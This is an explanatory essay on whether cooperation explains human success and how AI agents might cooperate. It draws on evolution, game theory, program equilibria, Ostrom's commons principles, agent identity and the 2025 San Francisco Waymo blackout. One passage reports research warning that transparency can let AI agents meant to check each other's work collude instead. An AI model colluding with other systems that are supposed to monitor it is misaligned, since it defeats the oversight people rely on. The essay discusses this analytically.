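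The 2023 article that quotes Tomasello raises a problem for all such evidence. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits, so the advantages of cooperation today don't explain why humans evolved a stronger inclination to cooperate than chimpanzees did. Hawkes and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy think child care may explain the difference. On this account, once mothers relied on helpers, babies who were good at engaging other people got more care. Human cooperation would then have begun with feeding children, long before anyone benefited from science or trade.

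### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known cultural explanation of human success in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises his argument that humans can live in so many habitats because of what cumulative cultural evolution has produced, rather than because individuals are especially clever. Culture is cumulative when people add to what they have learned from others, so that after many generations they can do things that none of them could have invented alone.

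Steven Pinker gives more credit to intelligence. In 2010 he argued that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", in which they use cause-and-effect reasoning to get around the defences of plants and animals. A person can design a better trap in an afternoon, while deer take thousands of generations to evolve to run faster. Pinker's account also includes cooperation and language, and holds that each of the three traits made the others more useful. Clever ideas are worth more to people who can trade them, and people can give an idea away and still have it.

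Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich replied in 2011 that intelligent people often cannot survive in an unfamiliar place without local knowledge. For example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but probably didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. They grew weaker as they ate more, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

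The example shows that intelligence is not enough to survive a few months in the desert. It doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant over the long run, since somebody had to discover how to prepare nardoo, perhaps through small accidents, reasoning, or both. Pinker and Henrich both treat living with others as necessary for human success, so premise 2 doesn't depend on which of them is closer to the truth. They disagree more about how much reasoning contributed.

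### Do larger populations know more?

If culture accumulates because people learn from each other, groups with more learners should have better technology. Henrich proposed a simple model of this in 2004. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or talent, and a large group is more likely to include one of them. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

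−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Skill grows if the result is above zero and declines if it is below. When α is five times β, a group needs about 80 learners to keep a skill from declining. When α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700, and at ten times about 12,000. Skills that are somewhat harder to copy therefore need a much larger population.

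Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. Kline and Boyd then tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), using fishing gear from ten Pacific island societies around the time of first European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and scored each tool's complexity. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef got one point and a baited crab trap got 16.

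Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Between these extremes, each doubling of the population goes with about a quarter more kinds of tools. Without Hawaii, the correlation between population and number of tools, both on a logarithmic scale, is still about 0.7. But nine or ten societies are a small sample, and there are exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and only 19 kinds of tools, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

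In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticise both the model and the evidence for it. The model's result depends on learners choosing to learn from the most skilled person. If children learn only from a parent of the same sex, which is close to what many studies of small societies report, the effect of population size disappears. People in Tasmania did stop making bone points, but these were easy to make. They kept making baskets, seaworthy canoes and other things that took more skill.

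Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two supported it, one by Kline and Boyd and the other a study of small-scale food producers by Mark Collard, who is one of the critics. In four of the other six, only environmental risk predicted how complex a society's technology was, perhaps because people make more specialised tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

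Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the critics had misunderstood the models and ignored much of the evidence. Kline and Boyd had already given a good reason to discount some of the negative results. On a continent, people can learn from neighbouring groups, so the size of one group is a poor measure of how many people share their knowledge. Islands are a better test because contact is easier to measure.

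Experiments have not settled whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving technology. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players build virtual fishing nets and arrowheads, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complex design. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier ones. The planes flew further over the generations only when people had seen just one, and people who learned by themselves improved by a similar amount. Those who saw more planes may have had too much to remember.

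The dispute weakens premise 2 less than it may seem to. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that larger societies may have better tools because they have specialists, who get more practice at their craft. A full-time canoe builder needs other people to supply his food. If this is right, the link between population and technology depends even more on cooperation than in Henrich's model, where a learner only needs to watch.

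### Bees that copy what they cannot invent

In 2024, two studies challenged the idea that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't discover for themselves. In one, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab aside before it could move a red one and reach some sugar. No bee solved it on its own, even in colonies that had access to the box for 24 days. The researchers trained a few bees by also rewarding the first step. When untrained bees foraged with them, 5 out of 15 learned both steps without getting a reward for the first.

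Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

These results make the human difference one of degree in at least one respect. Defenders of human uniqueness can reply that neither study shows cumulative culture, since humans designed the puzzles and taught the first solvers, and no animal improved on the method it had learned. The trained bees were only collecting sugar, so the results also show how far copying can go without cooperation. Teaching, by contrast, takes effort on someone else's behalf, and *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) finds little evidence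 of explicit teaching among apes, where adults mostly just let the young watch.

### From pin factories to bodies

People can benefit from what others know without learning it themselves. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided the making of pins into separate tasks and produced 48,000 pins a day. He thought each man could hardly have made 20 a day working alone, so by his estimate dividing the work made them at least 240 times as productive. Some modern products, such as Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, depend on suppliers in many countries.

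Trade is a form of cooperation even though, as Smith also pointed out, butchers and bakers supply dinner out of self-interest. Both sides of a sale are better off, and a specialist who has stopped growing food depends on strangers keeping their side of the bargain. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) models a population that divides into guilds and finds that this specialisation may let it maintain more skills but also make them easier to lose, because fewer people know each one.

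Dafoe and colleagues place human cooperation in a much longer history, citing the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who described several "major transitions" in evolution. In many of these, units that once reproduced independently became parts of something larger. Genes joined together in chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted the move from primate groups to human societies with language as another major transition.

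The history supports the claim that living things can achieve more by combining, but it is a poor guide to how people cooperate. Most cells in a body are genetically identical, and ants in a colony are usually close relatives. The cells also have almost no way to reproduce on their own except by becoming cancerous. Members of a forager band are mostly unrelated, have children of their own and can leave, so unlike cells, they need continuing reasons to stay together.

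### Cooperation and war

In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that war helped human cooperation evolve. They simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists give up some of their own gains to help their group, so selfish members do better within it. Hostile members lose the benefits of trade and may die fighting. Neither trait spreads easily alone, but a group with many members who have both can win wars and take over its rivals' territory. The simulated populations tended to end up either peaceful and mostly selfish, or warlike and altruistic within the group.

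The simulation shows only that war could have helped altruism to evolve. In 2009 Bowles estimated from archaeological and ethnographic records that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths among foragers, which would be enough for his theory. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg disagreed in 2013. They examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies and found that more than half involved one killer and one victim, often because of a personal quarrel. Archaeologists may never find enough skeletons to settle how common war was before farming.

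If Choi and Bowles are right, premise 2 is true but incomplete. Cooperation would still have been necessary for human success, but people would have developed it partly to defeat other people. That is a reason not to assume that whatever made humans cooperative would also make machines safe for outsiders.

### Does the argument carry over to machines?

Most of the evidence from humans is about either passing on knowledge or depending on what others do, and these two apply to machines in very different ways.

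A company can pass on a trained AI model's skills without a patient teacher, by copying the model onto thousands of computers. Every copy can do what the original could. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes both α and β zero. No skill is lost, even with a single learner, so there is no minimum population needed to keep it. But exact copying also brings no improvement, because improvement in the formula comes from variation among the copies. Progress has to come from further training or new ideas. AI has no obvious counterpart to the long human childhood and all the help it requires.

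Direct copying is much less useful when the agents' owners are rivals. A company has commercial reasons to keep what its agent has learned secret, so a rival's agent cannot simply copy it. The companies would have to negotiate over sharing it, with the same difficulties as in Indonesia's dispute over virus samples. Machines avoid the technical difficulty of passing on knowledge, but their owners can still face a cooperation problem.

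The argument from interdependence doesn't depend on how machines learn. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to secure places for its users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although every system does exactly what its makers asked, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

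Trivedi and colleagues trace such failures to the way developers train AI systems. In a standard model of learning, fixed rules determine how the world responds to an action. But once people start using a system, other people and machines notice what it does and change their behaviour, so data from before its release become a poor guide. The better the system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to break it, so greater intelligence may make the problem worse.

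The restaurant example is invented, but its reasoning is sound. A player with unlimited computing power still does better by defecting in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoffs stay the same. Trivedi and colleagues go further and call cooperation necessary for lasting good outcomes. That claim is partly true by definition, because they use "cooperation" for any process by which a society settles on good arrangements, including competition. It is less clear that every useful machine must be good at cooperating, since people could also change the rules, for example by charging a deposit for each booking.

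Several machines can form one party or many, depending on whom they serve. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an agent to write one large program. The copies need to divide the work and avoid undoing each other's changes, but if they all pursue the same goal, free riding is not a concern. If each copy instead negotiates for a different customer, the copies have separate interests, like the members of a foraging band, even though their software is identical. Evidence about trust between unrelated people is much more relevant to this second case.

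*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts that advanced intelligence will be a society of billions of humans and even more AI agents, rather than a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. AI agents can already split into copies, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. The paper also attributes earlier leaps in intelligence to new social arrangements, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than to better individual brains.

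Part of their evidence comes from inside single AI models. Earlier work by a group that included Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by producing something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct each other. The models learned to do this from being rewarded for correct answers, without being trained to debate. This suggests that disagreement can be useful for thinking. But the points of view all contribute to a single answer, and none of them can gain by deceiving the others or keeping a larger share of the reward, so the finding is only weak evidence about mixed-motive situations.

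The history is also less settled than Evans and colleagues suggest. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, they found that diet, not group size, predicted brain size. Even if human intelligence grew through social life, machines might develop differently, because engineers can enlarge a single system in ways evolution couldn't enlarge a skull. Evans and colleagues call the single-mind picture "almost certainly wrong", but an analogy with a few past transitions can't justify that much confidence.

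Cooperation helped humans spread across the world, but it did not help chimpanzees, whose forests people have cut down. Machines that became very good at cooperating only with each other might be just as successful without being any use to humans. The argument by Dafoe and colleagues works only if machines also cooperate with people, and human evolution offers no evidence that cooperation among machines would lead to this.

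## What would a machine need in order to cooperate?

Dafoe and colleagues explain the four cooperative capabilities with a series of small games. In the easiest one, a player only needs to understand what the other wants. In the hardest, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need a way to bind themselves or an institution that changes their incentives. People have ways of supplying each capability, but some of these carry over to machines much better than others. (The same abilities can also serve threats and deception.)

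### Guessing what the other side wants

Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between working on problem C and problem D. Row is happy with either as long as they work together. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row chooses, so anyone who knows Column's payoffs can predict Column's choice. Row then chooses C as well, and each gets 1. If Row doesn't know Column's payoffs, C is worthwhile only when Row thinks the chance of Column choosing C is above 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If Row thinks the odds are even, Row chooses D and gets 0, while Column gets 0.5. Both then do worse because Row guessed wrong, even though they had no conflict that mattered.

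People avoid such mistakes by asking, by remembering what someone chose last time, and by imagining themselves in the other person's place. They can also reason about what others believe about them. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed at least seven levels of "she thinks that he thinks", but suspect that two or three are enough in practice.

One machine version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's choices and works out which goals would explain them. But many goals can explain the same choices. A driver who takes the longer road every day may be avoiding a toll or enjoying the view. Researchers therefore build in assumptions about what people usually want, or let the person teach the program with well-chosen examples. Teaching works when the person wants the program to understand. Ana, who hid her free Tuesday in the scheduling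 poll, would give a program the same misleading evidence she gave Ben.

Machines that understand each other may still misread people. Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars worked well with one another but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in subtle ways, such as inching forward at junctions.

More understanding can even make cooperation harder. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because there is no later round for their choice to affect. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who follow this reasoning to the end earn 10 points each, while players who can't follow it, or who doubt that the other can, may cooperate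 for most of the game and earn nearly 30.

Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a public good when they had to decide quickly. But when 21 laboratories repeated the best-known of these experiments for a 2017 study, they found almost no difference in giving overall.

### When talk is enough

In the stag hunt, players can know each other's payoffs and still not know which animal to hunt, because hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. Talking can solve this problem. If player A says "stag" and player B believes it, B's best choice is to hunt stag, and then so is A's. A also has nothing to gain by lying, because in this version a hare is worth 0 to A whatever B does.

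Talk becomes much less useful if that last detail changes, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. Suppose hares are scarce, so that a hare hunter gets 0.5 when the other is away chasing the stag. Hunting stag together is still best for both, at 1 each. But now a hunter who has already decided to hunt hare also has a reason to say "stag". B can't tell which kind of hunter A is, so hearing A say "stag" is no longer good evidence of what A will do.

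Promises to cooperate are even less useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who plans to cooperate gains 3 if the other cooperates (3 instead of 0), and one who plans to defect gains 4 (5 instead of 1). Both would say "I'll cooperate", and the defector has more to gain from saying it, so a self-interested listener ignores the message.

People often do better than this. *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. When the experimenters simply let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, which game theory does not predict. Many people probably dislike breaking a promise, and talking also helps a group agree on a fair share. A machine would keep its word for such reasons only if its training had made it do so,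 and the other party would need some way to know that.

Communication also requires shared meanings. Scuba divers use a few hand signs, each with one precise meaning. Ordinary software similarly exchanges messages in fixed formats, which is very fast but only covers matters its designers foresaw. Agents built on language models can discuss almost anything with each other and with people, but with some ambiguity.

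Two programs can also use cryptography to find a day when Ana and Ben are both free without showing either of them the other's calendar. This would help people who have good reasons to keep their calendars private, but it wouldn't stop Ana from making false entries in hers.

### Making a promise worth believing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players already know everything about the game, so they need a way to commit. Suppose A can make a binding promise that B can check. Promising to cooperate no matter what would not help A, because B would defect, taking 5 and leaving A with 0. Promising to cooperate if and only if B does works much better, because B then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates.

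Conditional promises are harder to construct than simple ones, but they exist in politics. Under an American compact on presidential elections, states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state has to act alone.

More commonly, people cooperate because they expect to meet again. To derive when this works, let T be the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates (5 in the earlier example), R the payoff when both cooperate (3) and P the payoff when both defect (1). The discount factor, δ, is what a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. It is below 1 because players are impatient, or because the next round may never happen. As in the earlier example, each player responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

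- A player who keeps cooperating gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- A player who defects now gets T once and P for ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, as before. If the temptation T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. The formula doesn't include the payoff for cooperating alone, which is 0 in this game. That payoff doesn't affect whether established cooperation lasts, but it matters to someone deciding whether to start cooperating.

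Retaliating forever is also dangerous, because one misread message would end cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, lets the players resume cooperating. But its milder penalty deters defection less. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The player gains nothing by this if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

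Machines can meet again within a millisecond, so impatience hardly lowers δ. But their speed also lets them play many rounds before anyone notices a defection. If a defection stays hidden for *k* rounds, the defector collects T in each of them, and the condition for cooperation becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, δ must be at least about 0.93 if discovery takes ten rounds and 0.9993 if it takes a thousand. A trading agent that makes a thousand deals between audits therefore needs a very high chance of dealing with the same partners again after each deal for cooperation to be the better choice.

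### Programs that read each other

Programs can also make a kind of commitment that is hardly available to people. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. The Prisoner's Dilemma then works as follows:

1. Each player hands in a program instead of choosing a move, and a shared computer runs both programs.
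2. Both players hand in the same program. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not.
3. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
4. A player who hands in any other program breaks the match. The opponent's program then defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces the deal. The program is the conditional promise from the previous section in a form the other player can inspect before relying on it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

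Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if everyone else were trying to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, but also an unequal outcome in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time, giving A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it and agree on how to divide the gains.

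The original program is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text.

It would be better to check what the other program does. The obvious way is to run it and copy its move, but two programs that do this will run each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions one way of handling programs that never finish, which is to count them as defecting. That would give both players a payoff of 1.

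*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can simulate its opponent without the simulations going on forever. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each nested simulation has the same chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy that move. An opponent that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

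A machine could also look for proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate with differently written opponents and never cooperate with one that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes a descendant called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that its opponent will cooperate with it.

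Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if they search far enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by the theorem there is a proof for the copies to find.

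None of this is close to working for today's AI agents. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove how it will behave by reading them. Companies also keep their models secret, and a rival who could read one would still need assurance that the same model was running when the deal took place. Tamper-resistant hardware might provide that assurance, but it would not make the numbers easier to understand.

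Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as the fact that they come from the same family of models. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They regard this as a warning, because the agents they have in mind are supposed to check each other's work. The result is mildly encouraging for cooperation that people want, since it suggests that partial information may help. However, the programs are far simpler than a real model.

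### Fines, and who imposes them

If the players can't bind themselves, somebody else can change their payoffs. Suppose an authority fines anyone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Fine | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defect (5 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) | Both defect |
| 1.5 | Defect (3.5 against 3) | Cooperate (0 against −0.5) | One defects, the other cooperates |
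| 3 | Cooperate (3 against 2) | Cooperate (0 against −2) | Both cooperate |

Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Nobody then pays the fine, so the only cost is monitoring. A smaller fine can leave one player exploiting the other. (The middle row excludes random choices.) If the authority catches only a quarter of defections, the fine has to be above 8.

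People sometimes impose penalties themselves, even at their own expense. Sigmund (2007) describes the best-known experiment on this, which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Groups of four played six rounds of the public goods game without punishment. In six more, players could see what the others had given and pay one token to take three away from any of them. Contributions declined in the rounds without punishment but, in Sigmund's summary, quickly rose to almost 100 per cent in the rounds with it.

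A free rider in this game gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so it takes more than four tokens of punishment to make free riding a loss. The other three players could easily share that cost, but because punishment is also a public good, each would rather leave it to the other two. Fehr and Gächter made punishment even harder to explain by changing the groups every round, so that no one met the same person twice. A punisher might reform a free rider, but only strangers would benefit. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish largely because free riders make them angry.

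But people don't only punish free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. This time the groups stayed together for ten rounds. When students could punish each other, they gave an average of 90 per cent of their tokens in the most cooperative city and 29 per cent in the least cooperative.

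In most of the cities, students were similarly harsh on those who gave less than they did. The cities differed much more in how often students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities generous players were punished as much as free riders. Some of it looks like revenge. Students didn't know who had punished them, but the big contributors were the most likely suspects, and students who had just lost tokens were more likely to punish them. Where students often punished generous players, punishment did little to make low contributors give more.

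Such behaviour was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. This correlation across 16 groups of undergraduates can't establish causation. But the variation is hard to dismiss, because the students all faced the same rules and were similar in age and social class.

A programmer can make a machine punish free riders reliably and without anger, which removes one motive for revenge. The experiment suggests that the people or machines being punished also have to accept the penalty as deserved, or they may retaliate against whoever they think imposed it.

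### What lasting commons have in common

Ostrom looked for what the longest-lasting self-policed fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals had in common. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists the conditions she found, starting with clear boundaries, fair shares, a say in the rules and monitoring. P2P Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom's Eight Commons Governance Design Principles* continues the list with graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts. The last two principles concern outside authorities and large systems.

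Many AI agents already share resources of this kind. A free public database, for example, slows down for everyone when too many agents query it at once. Ostrom's conditions might translate like this:

| Ostrom's condition | A shared database used by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only registered agents have access |
| Costs in proportion to benefits, adapted to local conditions | Heavy users pay more |
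| Most of those affected can help change the rules | Owners of the agents vote on limits |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Users can inspect the record of queries |
| Sanctions that start small | Slower service first, exclusion later |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | An owner can appeal when the system blocks an agent by mistake |
| Government respects the users' right to organise | Competition law allows the agreement |
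| Smaller groups within larger ones, for big systems | Each region sets its own limits within a common cap |

The evidence for the conditions is fairly good for human communities. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that most of them supported Ostrom's list. But the villagers she studied had usually known each other for years, and the machine column is only an analogy. The difficulty for machines is that the registered list, the record of queries and the gradual sanctions are all useless if an excluded agent can come back the next minute under another name.

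### Who made the promise?

Cheating costs people their good reputation. This deterrent suits people because each of them has one body and one past. AI agents are different, as Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. A developer can copy an agent, split it into several branches or retrain it for another task, so it may have many successors or none. The prospect of losing future cooperation deters an agent from cheating only if it acts as though its successors' reputation matters.

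Even an agent that does act this way may be able to escape a bad record by changing its name. If it takes a new name each time it cheats, and each new partner trusts newcomers, it gets 5 in every round instead of 3, and honesty is never the better choice, whatever the discount factor. A registration fee of slightly more than 2 for each new name would remove the gain, as the fine did, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Copies of an agent can also recommend one another, so a thousand good reviews may come from a single source. And when a developer updates a model, its name keeps the same record even though its behaviour may have changed.

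Copies make cooperation easier in other respects. Two instances of one model can often predict each other well enough to coordinate without exchanging messages, and they resemble the identical programs in Tennenholtz's game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* extends the idea to agents that are similar but not identical. But copies that serve different customers have different instructions, so for this purpose they are no longer the same program.

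Perrault and Wilder add that agents may help their copies for different reasons. An agent that values its group's success as an end in itself should keep helping when its rewards conflict with its copy's, while an agent that helps only because the two share a goal should stop. These two kinds of agent may look the same until such a conflict arises, so a long record of cooperation among copies is weak evidence about how they will behave once they work for rivals.

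For agents that act on someone's behalf, it may be more practical to attach the reputation to the person or company they represent. A company can't change its identity as easily as its software can, and it can put down a deposit or face a lawsuit. It then has a reason to care how its agents behave in the future, even if the agents themselves have no such reason. This requires laws that hold owners responsible for their agents, and a reliable way for others to find out whose agent they are dealing with.

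## How is the growing presence of machines changing human cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues use examples rather than figures to support premise 3, that machines play an ever greater role in people's lives. They distinguish AI tools, such as translation software, from AI agents, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. The argument depends on growth in agents that deal with other parties.

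### Counting the agents

The best data are on robotaxis, because California requires their operators to report to a regulator. The companies supply the data themselves, but the reports are compulsory and cover every ride. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* counted 13.8 million rides in the state between August 2023 and December 2025 with Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The number of rides grew by about 15 per cent a month on average.

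Growth has since slowed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, but only about 8 per cent above the weekly peak in April. Between July and September, the cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger, so other road users meet them more often than the number of rides suggests.

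For other places, the figures are mostly company claims. Waymo said in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. This is plausible, since California alone accounted for about 330,000 a week in April. Baidu (2026) claims that its service Apollo Go, which operates mainly in China, provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 250,000 a week.

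These numbers are still small. Waymo's claimed rate is 26 million rides a year, about one for every 500 of the 13.5 billion trips (including deliveries) that Uber completed in 2025. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and brought in 0.29 per cent of the company's revenue.

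Agents inside companies are harder to count. When the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed managers in mid-2025, 23 per cent said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one area, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. Use has probably grown since. But managers can use the term "agent" loosely, and an agent that sorts a company's own invoices may never deal with anyone outside the company.

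Some agents negotiate with outsiders. In a Canadian pilot, Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers, and it reached a deal with 64 per cent of them. Walmart managers co-wrote the 2022 article that reported this, so it is a company claim too. Figures for AI shopping often count people who follow a chatbot's link to a shop and then buy something themselves.

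Machines have taken on the largest role in financial markets. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's message records from 2015 to study races between trading firms to exploit outdated prices. A typical large British share had about one race a minute, and the races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The winner usually beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is too fast for any person to take part. Automated pricing, which can keep prices high, was common in online shops by 2017. A European Commission inquiry that year found that about half of online retailers tracked their competitors' prices, and two thirds of those used software to do it.

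Premise 3 is therefore true even in the strict sense the argument needs, though the extent varies a great deal. Programs that respond to other parties are routine in stock trading and online pricing, but they provide only a tiny fraction of taxi rides. Nobody has measured well how often they buy or bargain on people's behalf.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts Waymo's national fleet at about 3,000 cars, so the 1,500 figure may well count stops rather than separate cars.

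The cars followed a sensible rule, which was to treat a junction with an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop. This worked early on, according to Waymo's testimony in The Voice of San Francisco. But in uncertain cases, a car could send a remote operator a request to confirm its choice, and more and more cars did so as the evening went on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated burst of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked the road.

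Waymo had 70 remote operators. In a hypothetical case where 700 cars ask for help at once and each operator can answer one car a minute, the last car waits ten minutes. Each request is reasonable on its own, since a short pause is safer than a wrong guess, but it also makes the other cars wait longer.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The number of instances is a poor measure of the harm, because even one stalled car can delay an ambulance.

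Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. All the robotaxis belonged to one company, so there was no conflict of interest between them. This was mainly a coordination failure, within the fleet and between the company and the city.

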